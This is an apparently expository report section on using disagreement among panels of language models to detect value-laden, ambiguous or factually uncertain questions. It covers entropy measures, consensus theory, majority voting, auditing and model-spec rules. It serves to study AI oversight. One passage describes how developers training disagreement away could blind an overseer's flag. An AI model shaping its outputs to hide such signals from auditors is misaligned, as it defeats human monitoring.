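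Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, give a way to measure this. They studied people who rated such things as hate speech, moral choices and political opinions, and described each person with a *value profile*, a short list in ordinary language. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the answer and *V* the value. H(*Y*|*X*) is the entropy of the answer when only the question is known, and H(*Y*|*X*,*V*) is the average entropy that remains when the value is known too. The uncertainty removed by knowing the value is

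H(*Y*|*X*) − H(*Y*|*X*,*V*).

Suppose a panel of models splits 50/50 on a question about euthanasia, which is 1 bit of entropy. Telling the models to prioritize one value changes the split to 90/10, and telling them to prioritize another changes it to 10/90. Each of these splits has 0.47 bits of entropy, so knowing the value removes 0.53 bits. Now suppose the panel also splits 50/50 on whether a railway station opened before 1865. Telling the models to prioritize autonomy gives them no information about the station, so the split should stay at 50/50 and knowing the value should remove no entropy.

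| Question | Yes under value A | Yes under value B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Did the station open before 1865? | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A question on which both prompts push towards yes | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

The last row shows how the formula can mislead when applied to models. Sorensen and colleagues studied human raters, who already had their values, so the overall split was the average over people with different values. An overseer who assigns values to a panel can change that average. If the panel began at 50/50 and both prompts moved it to 90/10, subtracting 0.47 from the original 1 bit would again give 0.53, even though switching from one value to the other changed nothing. The overseer should therefore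 calculate H(*Y*|*X*) from the average of the answers given under the different values. The formula then gives the mutual information used earlier to measure disagreement between models, with values in place of models.

One of the paper's examples resembles the euthanasia row. A trained model predicted how people would judge the choice not to get a vaccine. It gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent for a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94 per cent for one that put the collective good first. Knowing the profile removes about 0.8 of the 1.2 bits of uncertainty. The researchers had picked these two profiles out of 100 because their predictions differed most, so this is close to the largest effect they could have found for that question.

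The typical effect was much smaller. On a set of American opinion-survey questions, value profiles removed 12 per cent of the uncertainty (0.117 of 0.987 nats). Adding details such as education, income and party raised the figure to 16 per cent. Some of the remaining uncertainty could still reflect values, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had guessed each person's profile from some of their answers, and a fairly small model then had to predict the rest. An overseer who holds the wrong value fixed, or describes the right one badly, will likewise see little change even on a question that depends on values.

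A large effect can also mislead. The prompt that produced the profiles asked for a person's "values or beliefs", so the profiles may have included some beliefs about facts. An overseer can write prompts that ask only for values, but a model given those values may still change its answers about facts. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas and found that personas moved the models' political positions, with wider shifts in larger models. The study did not establish whether answers about facts move too, but they might. A model told to care most about low-paid workers could start answering like a campaigner and deny that a minimum wage ever costs jobs, while the same model told to care about small firms could insist that it does. The formula would then report a large value effect for a factual question.

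One precaution is to ask, under each value, some factual questions with known answers that are on the same topic as the disputed question and about as hard. If the models' answers to these change from one value to another, the overseer can't trust the test. It may also help to ask what follows from a value, given the stated facts, instead of telling the model to be someone who holds it. The value has to be general, because one like "Euthanasia should be legal" would make any obedient panel agree simply by dictating the answer.

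An overseer might need to try only a few contrasting values for familiar political questions, but more for unusual moral ones. On the opinion survey, sorting people into two profiles captured more than half of the information that their own earlier answers provided. One group was mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. Moral judgements about a wide range of situations were much harder to group.

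For many questions, more than one test changes the models' answers. Suppose a panel splits three to two on whether a drug is safe. One model changes its answer after reading the trial data, and another after being told that "safe" means a rate of serious harm below one in ten thousand. All five now put the probability that the drug meets this standard at 97 per cent, but they still don't agree on whether to call it safe. They all approve the drug when told that approving a harmful drug is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one, and all refuse when told that it is 99 times as bad. The overseer has therefore traced the disagreement to a factual gap, an unclear word and a value judgement.

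If none of the tests shrinks the disagreement, the overseer should record the cause as unknown. The evidence needed to settle a factual question may have been lost, or the disagreement may depend on a value that nobody thought to test.

### Clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, automated a similar test for unclear questions. The ensembles described earlier keep the question the same and vary the model. This method keeps the model the same and varies the question. A second model, or the same one with a different prompt, writes several clarified versions of the question. The first model answers each version repeatedly, and the software averages the results. The total uncertainty then divides into two parts:

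total uncertainty = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification.

The paper's example is the question "Who is the president of this country?" Suppose four clarifications each name a different country, and the model assigns all its probability to one name for each. Averaging the answers gives four equally likely names, or 2 bits of uncertainty, all from the unclear question. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between two names for each country, the total is 3 bits, with 2 still coming from the unclear question and 1 from the model's lack of knowledge.

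The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, using AmbigQA, a set of questions, some of which have a hidden ambiguity. For example, the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country. They also wrote AmbigInst, a set of tasks with more obviously unclear instructions. The table shows the AUROC for detecting the unclear cases.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
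| Entropy of the model's repeated answers | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Total uncertainty of an ensemble | 0.55 | not tested |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarification ensembling with the dataset's own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

This is a rare direct comparison of an ensemble, a direct question to a model and a conditioning method. It favours conditioning, but the ensemble was one model prompted with five different sets of worked examples, which probably produces much less variety than a panel of models from five developers. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for AmbigQA, so part of conditioning's advantage there may come from using a stronger model. A stronger model can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as large on AmbigInst, where GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifications.

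The last row shows that the method works very well when somebody has already identified the ambiguity, but much less well when a model has to find it. The same is likely true of values.

Hou and colleagues' method would extend easily to values, though they did not test this. They clarify the instruction and the question separately to see which one causes the uncertainty. An overseer could have a model write one set of factual assumptions, one of definitions and one of values, then compare how much the answers change within each set.

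### One answer key or several

Anthropologists have faced a related problem. A researcher asks villagers which illnesses are contagious and gets different answers, without knowing which answers are accepted locally or which villagers are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among the villagers, an approach called *cultural consensus theory*.

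It makes three assumptions. There is one answer key for the whole group, people answer independently of one another, and all the questions are equally difficult. Each person *i* knows the answer to a question with probability *D*<sub>*i*</sub>, called their *competence*, and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Someone with a competence of 0.7 on five-option questions should get 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 76 per cent, right. Two people give the same answer if both know it or if a guess happens to match, which works out as

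chance of a match = *D*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − *D*<sub>*i*</sub>*D*<sub>*j*</sub>)/*L*.

Suppose three models answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree on 86 per cent of them, the first and third on 81.5 per cent, and the second and third on 78 per cent. Solving the formula for each pair gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 as the products of their competences. The only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The overseer has estimated, without an answer key, how much each model knows, and can give the better-informed models more weight in working out the answers.

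The calculation fails when the models don't all share one answer key. Suppose models A and B always match, C and D always match, but A and C match only half the time, as two guessers would. If there were a single key, the first two facts would mean that every model has a competence of 1, but the third would mean that A or C has a competence of 0. The panel therefore contains two groups with different answer keys.

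Real data are less tidy, so researchers put the correlations between all pairs of respondents in a table and calculate its *eigenvalues*. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one shared answer key can explain, and the second how much a separate pattern adds. If four models all correlate at 0.64, the first two eigenvalues are 2.92 and 0.36, a ratio of about eight to one. In the example with two camps, both are 2. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* gives the usual rule that a ratio below three to one suggests more than one "correct" answer in the group. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies the same threshold to people's knowledge of food.

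An overseer could use cultural consensus theory to test whether a panel of models disagrees in a patterned way. If the models make scattered errors about railway stations, their answers should still fit a single answer key, with low estimated competence, but answers that reflect two consistent political outlooks should not. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory to estimate separate sets of beliefs for subgroups, which could show which models belong to which subgroup.

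But the test applies to a batch of related questions and can't classify a single one. Two answer keys can also reflect a difference in knowledge rather than values. Models whose training text ends before October 2026 would split from models with later text on questions about recent mathematics. When the data don't fit, Romney and colleagues infer only that the topic is not a matter of shared culture, that the respondents lack common knowledge of it, or that something else has gone wrong. A single key doesn't show that the questions are factual either, because a community can share its values as completely as its knowledge of plants. If models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, the independence assumption fails and their shared errors will look like competence.

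In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. They prompted the models to answer the World Values Survey as people in each of ten countries would, and compared the results with real respondents' answers. On attitudes to science and technology, the models' shared answers matched people's on fewer than half of the items. Yet a single answer key explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the pattern among the models than among people. On religious values, the models' shared answers matched people's on 80 to 100 per cent of items, but the models again agreed with one another more than people did. The models agreed less than people did in a few areas, most clearly on happiness in countries with little ethnic diversity.

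A panel can therefore pass the test for a single answer key even when the key its models share is wrong. The extra agreement may be partly an effect of the study's design. Five of the ten models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and each model supplied six sets of answers, neither of which fits the assumption that respondents answer independently.

### Asking one model, or asking people

An overseer could skip the panel and ask one strong model whether a question depends on values. Researchers already use models for this kind of sorting. The classification prompt in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* has three categories: propositions of fact, such as "GMO foods are harmful to human health"; propositions of value, such as the claim that the death penalty is morally unacceptable; and propositions of policy, about what people should do. *VAL-Bench* uses a model to find issues on which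 people disagree because of values, priorities, interpretations or interests, "not just factual errors".

The advantage is that one model can recognise a dispute even if every model would take the same side. Any of the nine models that sided with Greece over the Aegean islands could probably have explained that Turkey disagrees. But the overseer has to ask directly whether a question is disputed. In an early trial for *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, GPT-4o usually picked a side on disputed questions unless the prompt offered a neutral answer.

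The risk is that the model sorts questions by how controversial the topic sounds. It might label the effect of a minimum wage on employment as value-laden because politicians argue about it, and miss a value judgement in a dull question about drug approval. There is some evidence of the first mistake. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge whether answers on public issues were appropriate, with different standards for issues with a consensus and issues on which views legitimately differ. In the cases where they did worst, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes required several perspectives on matters that were broadly settled in the country concerned. There is also no second opinion to reveal when a single model treats one of its own values as a fact.

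Asking a model directly worked poorly in Hou and colleagues' comparison, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.58, but the model was GPT-3.5 and the task was detecting ambiguity. Current models are far more capable, and telling a fact from a value is often easier than spotting a hidden ambiguity. Asking one strong current model might well work better than measuring disagreement across a panel, which would remove much of the reason for using disagreement.

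Surveys measure whether people actually disagree, which neither method can do. But they are slow and expensive, and they cover only the questions that somebody has asked. They also can't identify the cause of a disagreement without further tests, because people disagree about facts too. In Sorensen and colleagues' data, political ideology predicted survey answers better than any other single personal characteristic, but liberals and conservatives often differ in both their factual beliefs and their values. To tell which explains a split along party lines, researchers would have to ask about both and then compare people who share the same factual beliefs.

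### A decisive test

To find out how well disagreement sorts questions, researchers would need a few hundred questions whose type is already known. People with differing political and religious views should assign the types, since a model might share the panel's blind spots. Each person would apply the working test for value-laden questions. A question would count as value-laden, factual or dependent on a contested premise only if people from opposing camps classified it the same way. Questions such as whether a fetus is a person, where the camps may not agree on what the facts are, would go into a separate group.

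The choice of factual questions would largely determine the result, because almost any method can distinguish questions about euthanasia from questions about the boiling point of water. The comparison has to include factual questions that models find hard, in the same yes-or-no form as the value-laden ones. Researchers can't match the two groups on error rate, since value-laden questions don't have one, but they could use another measure, such as how confident people feel about their answers. They should also include controversial factual questions and uncontroversial value-laden ones, or they may end up testing whether panels of models can detect controversy.

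The results should give a separate AUROC for each cause. Suppose a panel scores 0.95 at telling value-laden questions from easy factual ones and 0.50 at telling them from hard factual ones. If half of the factual questions are easy, the combined AUROC is 0.725, even though the panel does no better than chance on the hard ones. Contested premises also need their own figure, because a panel might detect unclear definitions well and values badly. With 200 questions in each group, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. Comparing the panel with a single strong model, the conditioning tests and a human survey on the same questions would show whether the panel adds anything.

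*Arbiters of Ambivalence* already provides some of the material. Its *No-Consensus Benchmark* groups about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, by the source of the disagreement.

| Category | Example | Likely type under the working test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Should one patient undergo a procedure that will paralyse them, to save four others from paralysis? | Value-laden |
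| Subjective topics | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | Value-laden, as a matter of taste |
| Cultural and social norms | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? | Value-laden, or factual if it asks what a society accepts |
| Controversial questions | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | Mixed; this example is factual |
| Causal ambiguity | Did a father who stopped to help a stranger cause his son's later injury? | Contested premise |
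| Ambiguous inferences | Which of two events better explains how a short story ends? | Mostly factual, with too little evidence |
| Known unknowns | Are there parallel universes? | Factual, but unanswered |

As the right-hand column shows, these categories would need relabelling before anyone could use them to test the proposal. The benchmark also contains no settled facts for comparison, and only four of its ten datasets record how people's answers divided.

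Nachshoni and colleagues' dataset could supply harder factual questions. It has 269 items on which the sources conflict and 408 on which they don't. Each item includes the relevant passages, so researchers could also use the dataset to test the effect of supplying evidence. A reviewer who checked 40 items confirmed 92 per cent of the marked conflicts. But all the questions are about climate or health, and none has a label for values.

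If the two collections were simply combined, a method could score well by recognising the topic, if most of the factual questions were about climate and health and most of the value-laden ones about family quarrels and taste. Researchers could avoid this by writing pairs of questions on the same topic, such as whether the death penalty reduces murder and whether a state should have it, so that a panel couldn't tell them apart by topic alone.

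## Using disagreement to guide oversight

Until someone runs such a test, nobody knows how often a flag is right, but an overseer can calculate what different success rates would mean. In an illustrative batch of 10,000 questions, 1,000 are value-laden and the rest are factual. A panel that flags 60 per cent of the value-laden questions and 20 per cent of the factual ones would flag 600 correctly and 1,800 wrongly, so 25 per cent of its flags would be correct. Of the 7,600 questions left unflagged, 400 would be value-laden.

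### What a flag is worth

In this example, the panel is three times as likely to flag a value-laden question as a factual one. The odds that a question is value-laden are 1 to 9 before the panel answers. A flag triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. For most flags to be correct, the panel would have to be more than nine times as likely to flag a value-laden question as a factual one.

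The flag is still useful, because 600 of the 2,400 flagged questions are value-laden, whereas 2,400 questions picked at random would include only 240. A second test can raise the share of flags that are correct. The overseer might run conditioning tests on the flagged questions, or ask one strong model whether each depends on values. Suppose this test keeps 80 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the 840 remaining flags, 480 would be correct, or 57 per cent. But the test would also drop 120 value-laden questions that the panel had flagged, raising the number missed from 400 to 520, more than half of all value-laden questions.

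The table compares this with other ways of combining the two tests, on the assumption that the second test would work equally well on questions the panel did not flag.

| Rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Value-laden questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel only | 600 | 1,800 | 25% | 400 |
| Both tests must flag the question | 480 | 360 | 57% | 520 |
| Second test only | 800 | 1,800 | 31% | 200 |
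| Either test may flag the question | 920 | 3,240 | 22% | 80 |

The best rule depends on how much harm missing a value-laden question does compared with the cost of a review. With the panel alone, one in four flagged questions is value-laden, as is one in 19 unflagged questions. If a miss does less than four times as much harm as a review costs, no questions are worth reviewing. If it does more than 19 times as much, every question is worth reviewing. Between those two figures, only the flagged questions are. A company that runs a casual chatbot may fall below this range, and a hospital may well be above it.

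### Responding to the cause

If the conditioning tests suggest that the models lack a fact, someone such as an archivist (for the railway station) or a pharmacologist (for a drug dose) should check the evidence. If the evidence no longer exists, the overseer should report the range of plausible answers.

More evidence will not always resolve a dispute that looks factual. *Taxi* (2026) examined AI agents that decide whether reported security flaws in software are real. It scored how similar the agents' investigations were, with 1 meaning an identical mix of actions. Two different models on the same report scored 0.58 on average, and pairs that reached opposite verdicts were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order, but one called an unrestricted database volume a vulnerability and the other called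 it a false positive. The models may have lacked a shared standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and reading more files would not have given them one.

When a disagreement is about a definition, whoever maintains the rule should clarify it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the usual reasons for updating the company's rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends revising a codebook until further clarification no longer resolves disagreements. The overseer should also publish the definition with the answer, so that people who would have chosen a different definition can tell what the answer means.

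A value dispute should go to whoever has the authority to decide it. That may be the board for a hospital budget, but often it is the person who asked. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply first tells the user that only they can decide, then helps them think about what has changed. The document lists a plain "yes" as a violation because it answers the question for the user.

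When a question doesn't require one decision for everyone, the overseer can have the model present several positions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes judging such an answer by whether as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, which can be tested by showing it to people from both sides. This standard would work badly for a factual dispute, since people who believe that the Earth is flat might approve only of an answer that treats its shape as an open question. The overseer therefore needs to identify the cause of a disagreement before asking for balance.

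If the tests leave the cause unknown, the overseer can at least tell the user that the models disagreed and what each one answered.

### Why a majority vote cannot settle values

Taking the majority answer can work for factual questions because each model's answer is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the models. If five models are each right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on one model. An overseer can check which case applies by testing the models on questions with known answers.

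Someone who believes in moral truths might argue that the same reasoning applies to euthanasia, because if competent judges tend to recognise moral truths, their agreement is evidence of what is right. But the overseer would need a reason to think models do better than chance on such questions, and there is no agreed answer key to test them with. The models' errors would probably not be independent either, since developers train them towards chosen positions. OpenAI argues that greater capability will not solve the problem, because "intelligence alone" does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

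A vote among citizens has authority because they have to live with the result and each has an equal claim to a say in it. The models on a panel have no such claim, and whoever selects them can determine the result. If a panel favours legal euthanasia by three to two, replacing one of the three with another version of a model that opposes it reverses the verdict.

What most people think is a factual question, and the overseer could answer it better with a survey than with the models' vote, especially since models often agree with one another more than people do.

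### When a decision cannot wait

Sometimes waiting for the right person to decide does more harm than either answer would. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed at night and two patients who need it, and the models it consults disagree about which patient should come first. The ethics committee does not meet until Thursday. The committee can prepare for such cases by choosing a default in advance, such as letting the senior doctor on duty decide. It then still determines how these cases are handled, though it does not decide each one.

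OpenAI uses defaults in a similar way. It describes them as "overridable starting points" that apply when neither the user nor the application's developer has stated a preference. They make a model's behaviour predictable.

The main objection is that a default can become the final decision, because people are often too busy to override it. Defaults also favour somebody, even when they sound neutral. "First come, first served", for example, helps patients who live near the hospital. The overseer should therefore prefer a default that is easy to reverse, record each time it applies, and have the committee review those cases later. If a chatbot user only wants information, choosing a side is rarely urgent, so describing the main positions is usually a sensible default.

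### Finding gaps in rules and choosing what people review

Several groups have used disagreement between models to direct human attention. Developers can use it to find faults in their models' rules, as *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* did with OpenAI's. Models can also disagree under clear rules and agree under contradictory ones, so *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) instead looks for contradictions in the written rules before anyone uses them to train or test a model.

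Disagreement between people and models can also expose mistakes in a test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI built 596 prompts, each with a short marking guide, to measure whether its models follow the *Model Spec*. The researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts of an automated grader that used the guide. When the two differed, someone checked whether the fault lay in the guide, the grader's reading of it or the human label.

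Nakamura, Tan and Yean recommend that researchers coding large collections of text first code a small random sample by hand. The researchers then run several models on further samples and review the texts on which the models disagree, since these are more likely than random texts to reveal problems with the codebook. Before relying on disagreement in this way, researchers should drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreement may only mean that it can't follow the instructions.

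### Carrying ambiguity into statistics

Some questions will stay ambiguous however much work goes into the rules. If an overseer forces an answer to each one and averages them, the result looks more certain than it is. Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose reporting a range instead, which they call *ambiguity-aware bounds*.

Suppose *N* texts each get a label *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *A*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if text *i* is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. The share of texts that deserve a yes lies between

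lower bound = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *A*<sub>*i*</sub>)*Y*<sub>*i*</sub>

and

upper bound = (1/*N*) × Σ [(1 − *A*<sub>*i*</sub>)*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> + *A*<sub>*i*</sub>].

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts each as a yes. The formula assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct.

For example, a regulator might want to know what share of 1,000 chatbot answers were harmful. The models label 300 of them harmful, which suggests 30 per cent. But 80 of the 1,000 answers are ambiguous, including 30 of those labelled harmful. The share is therefore 27 per cent if none of the ambiguous answers count as harmful and 35 per cent if they all do. If people disagree about those 80 answers because they have different values, the regulator's choice of whose values to adopt could change the result by up to 8 percentage points.

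Reviewing every text for ambiguity would be slow, so the method uses disagreement between models as a first guess and corrects it with a random sample. Let *M*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the models' disagreement marks text *i* as ambiguous. Let *S*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the text is in the sample that people review, and let π be the chance of being in that sample. The corrected value, which replaces *A*<sub>*i*</sub> in both bounds, is

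*M*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*S*<sub>*i*</sub>/π)(*A*<sub>*i*</sub> − *M*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Suppose the models only guessed that the 80 answers were ambiguous, and people now review a random 10 per cent of all the answers. They find two ambiguous answers that the models had agreed were harmless, and no other mistakes. Each of the two has a corrected value of 0 + (1/0.1)(1 − 0) = 10, because it represents itself and about nine similar answers outside the sample. The estimated number of ambiguous answers rises from 80 to 100, and the range widens to 27 to 37 per cent.

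The range becomes unnecessarily wide if reviewers wrongly call a clear text ambiguous, but it may become too narrow and give false confidence if they overlook an ambiguous one. The researchers therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. If many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### When the panel agrees

Most of these methods start from disagreement. Disagreement is a good reason to examine a question, but agreement is a much weaker reason to skip one, because models can also agree when they share an error or share values. In the illustrative batch, knowing that a question wasn't flagged lowers the chance that it is value-laden only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

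*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) presents a method for deciding when agreement between models needs checking. A panel of three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, judged whether short claims were true without looking anything up. To make false claims, Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in claims that a fact-checking dataset marks as supported. An overseer who checks only disagreements will never look at a false claim that all three models accept.

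The method first tests the panel on claims with known answers and calculates

false-consensus lift = share of false claims that all the models accept / share expected if their errors were independent.

If three models each accept 40 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same false claim 6.4 per cent of the time. If they actually do so 16 per cent of the time, the lift, or the ratio of the actual rate to the expected one, is 2.5. The method classes a panel as high-risk if the lift is above 1.5, the average correlation between the models' errors is above 0.15, and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. When the majority of a high-risk panel accepts a claim, the same models judge it again using a trusted source, but claims the majority rejects are not judged again.

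The table gives average results for claims with altered numbers. Each test batch contained 150 true and 150 false claims.

| What gets checked against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Model calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the majority decides | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims on which the models disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Claims that the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
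| Every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements left 20.1 per cent of false claims accepted, all of which the three models had accepted unanimously. JuryProbe caught these with about the same number of calls, but it accepted fewer true claims because it never rechecked rejections. Checking everything gave the best results but took about twice as many calls, and in practice finding a trusted source for every claim would be a larger burden than the extra calls.

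The task was easy because those sources directly contradicted the altered claims. In a harder test with scientific claims, a simple keyword search supplied the sources. The share of false claims accepted still fell from 21 to about 2 per cent, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60 to about 30 per cent. Larger models needed sources too. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously. Checking the claims against the abstracts of published papers reduced the 44 to two.

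The method does not guarantee that a panel it classes as low-risk is safe. It also works only for factual questions, because no trusted source can show that all the models are wrong about, for example, whether euthanasia should be legal. An overseer who wants to find shared values therefore has to ask people.

### Auditing unflagged questions

The overseer should regularly pick some unflagged questions at random and have reviewers classify them. The choice has to be random because reviewers who pick for themselves will tend to choose topics that already sound controversial. The reviewers should come from different political and religious backgrounds and see flagged and unflagged questions mixed together, without being told which are which.

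A fairly small audit can show roughly how many value-laden questions went unflagged. In the illustrative batch, a sample of 300 from the 7,600 unflagged questions would contain about 16 value-laden ones, and the overseer could then estimate that between about 200 and 600 of the 7,600 are value-laden. If the sample contained none, around 75 of the unflagged questions could still be value-laden, because a sample of 300 can't rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

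The overseer can audit high-stakes topics more heavily, as long as the overall estimate corrects for the extra sampling. If medical questions are five times as likely to be in the sample as others, each one should count for a fifth as much. If many of the misses share a topic, such as territorial disputes on which all the models take the same side, the overseer can also send that whole topic to people.

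### Thresholds and changing panels

A small panel allows few thresholds for flagging a question. Five models that answer yes or no can only agree, split four to one, or split three to two, so the main choice is whether to flag a question when just one model's answer differs. A larger panel allows finer distinctions but costs more to run.

The overseer should choose the threshold using one set of questions and test it on another, since a threshold will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it. Zhou and Lin set their thresholds before the final tests, but results close to a threshold were still unstable. For one type of altered claim, the method classed the panel as high-risk in eight of ten random splits of the data. A model's answers can also change when a question is repeated. Grynets and colleagues found that a model used to judge software translations changed its verdict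 on 16.2 per cent of repeated items, even with its randomness set to zero. The overseer should therefore have the panel answer again when a score is near the threshold.

A panel can change without the overseer doing anything. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and several other models from ChatGPT between February and August 2026. It also updated models without changing their names. In January it shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time, lowered one setting further than intended, and restored that setting in February. The retirements did not affect access through OpenAI's API, so the API is a better way to run a panel than ChatGPT. If an update changes one model's answer, a four-to-one split can become three to two and cross the threshold, even though the question is the same.

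The overseer should record which version gave each answer and repeat a fixed set of a few hundred questions after every update. It should also test again when new kinds of question appear. Zhou and Lin's method had classed one panel as low-risk, but when they replaced all the false claims with ones containing altered numbers, the panel accepted up to 43 per cent of them. A new test with labelled claims would have revealed this problem, which the earlier result did not show.

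### Developers' rules on contested questions

The biggest threat to the flag may be developers' own rules about which questions models should treat as contested. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* asks for evidence-based answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as the legality of euthanasia, it says a model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But a model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should not feign neutrality where there is no moral ambiguity, such as on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

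The rules have since changed. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect their answers to questions with a contested premise. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases, which are the most likely to divide a panel.

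Anthropic has similar aims. One trait it has published for Claude is to "avoid taking strong partisan stances" on issues that Claude believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, so Claude has to judge which questions qualify. A balanced answer from Claude does not show whether the evidence or the values are in dispute, because Anthropic asks for balance in both cases in Claude's constitution.

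Rules like these can hide a panel's disagreement behind balanced answers, and asking for a plain yes or no may not reveal the models' leanings either. When a user insists that the model pick a side, the 2025 *Model Spec* lets it flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. Five models that did this would often disagree, but only by chance, and the disagreement would disappear once the overseer subtracted within-model variation.

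Guo and Wolfe found that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed its developer's rules on 87 per cent of their test prompts, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-4o. As compliance improves and developers borrow from one another's rules, disagreement on contested questions may shrink. Developers might also deliberately train it away if a regulator began treating flags as a sign of trouble.

Suppose this lowered the share of value-laden questions that the panel flags from 60 to 20 per cent, the same as for factual ones. In the illustrative batch, the panel would then flag 200 value-laden questions and 1,800 factual ones. Only 10 per cent of the flags would be correct, which is no better than picking questions at random. The total number of flags would fall only from 2,400 to 2,000, so the overseer might not notice the problem. A random audit would reveal it, because the share of value-laden questions among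 the unflagged ones would have risen from about 5 to 10 per cent.

To make up for the lost signal, the overseer could look at the form of the answers as well as their content. If all five models answer a question by setting out opposing views, their developers' rules have probably led them to treat it as contested, so the overseer can flag it. This would flag the euthanasia question, but not a question on which all the models confidently take the same side.
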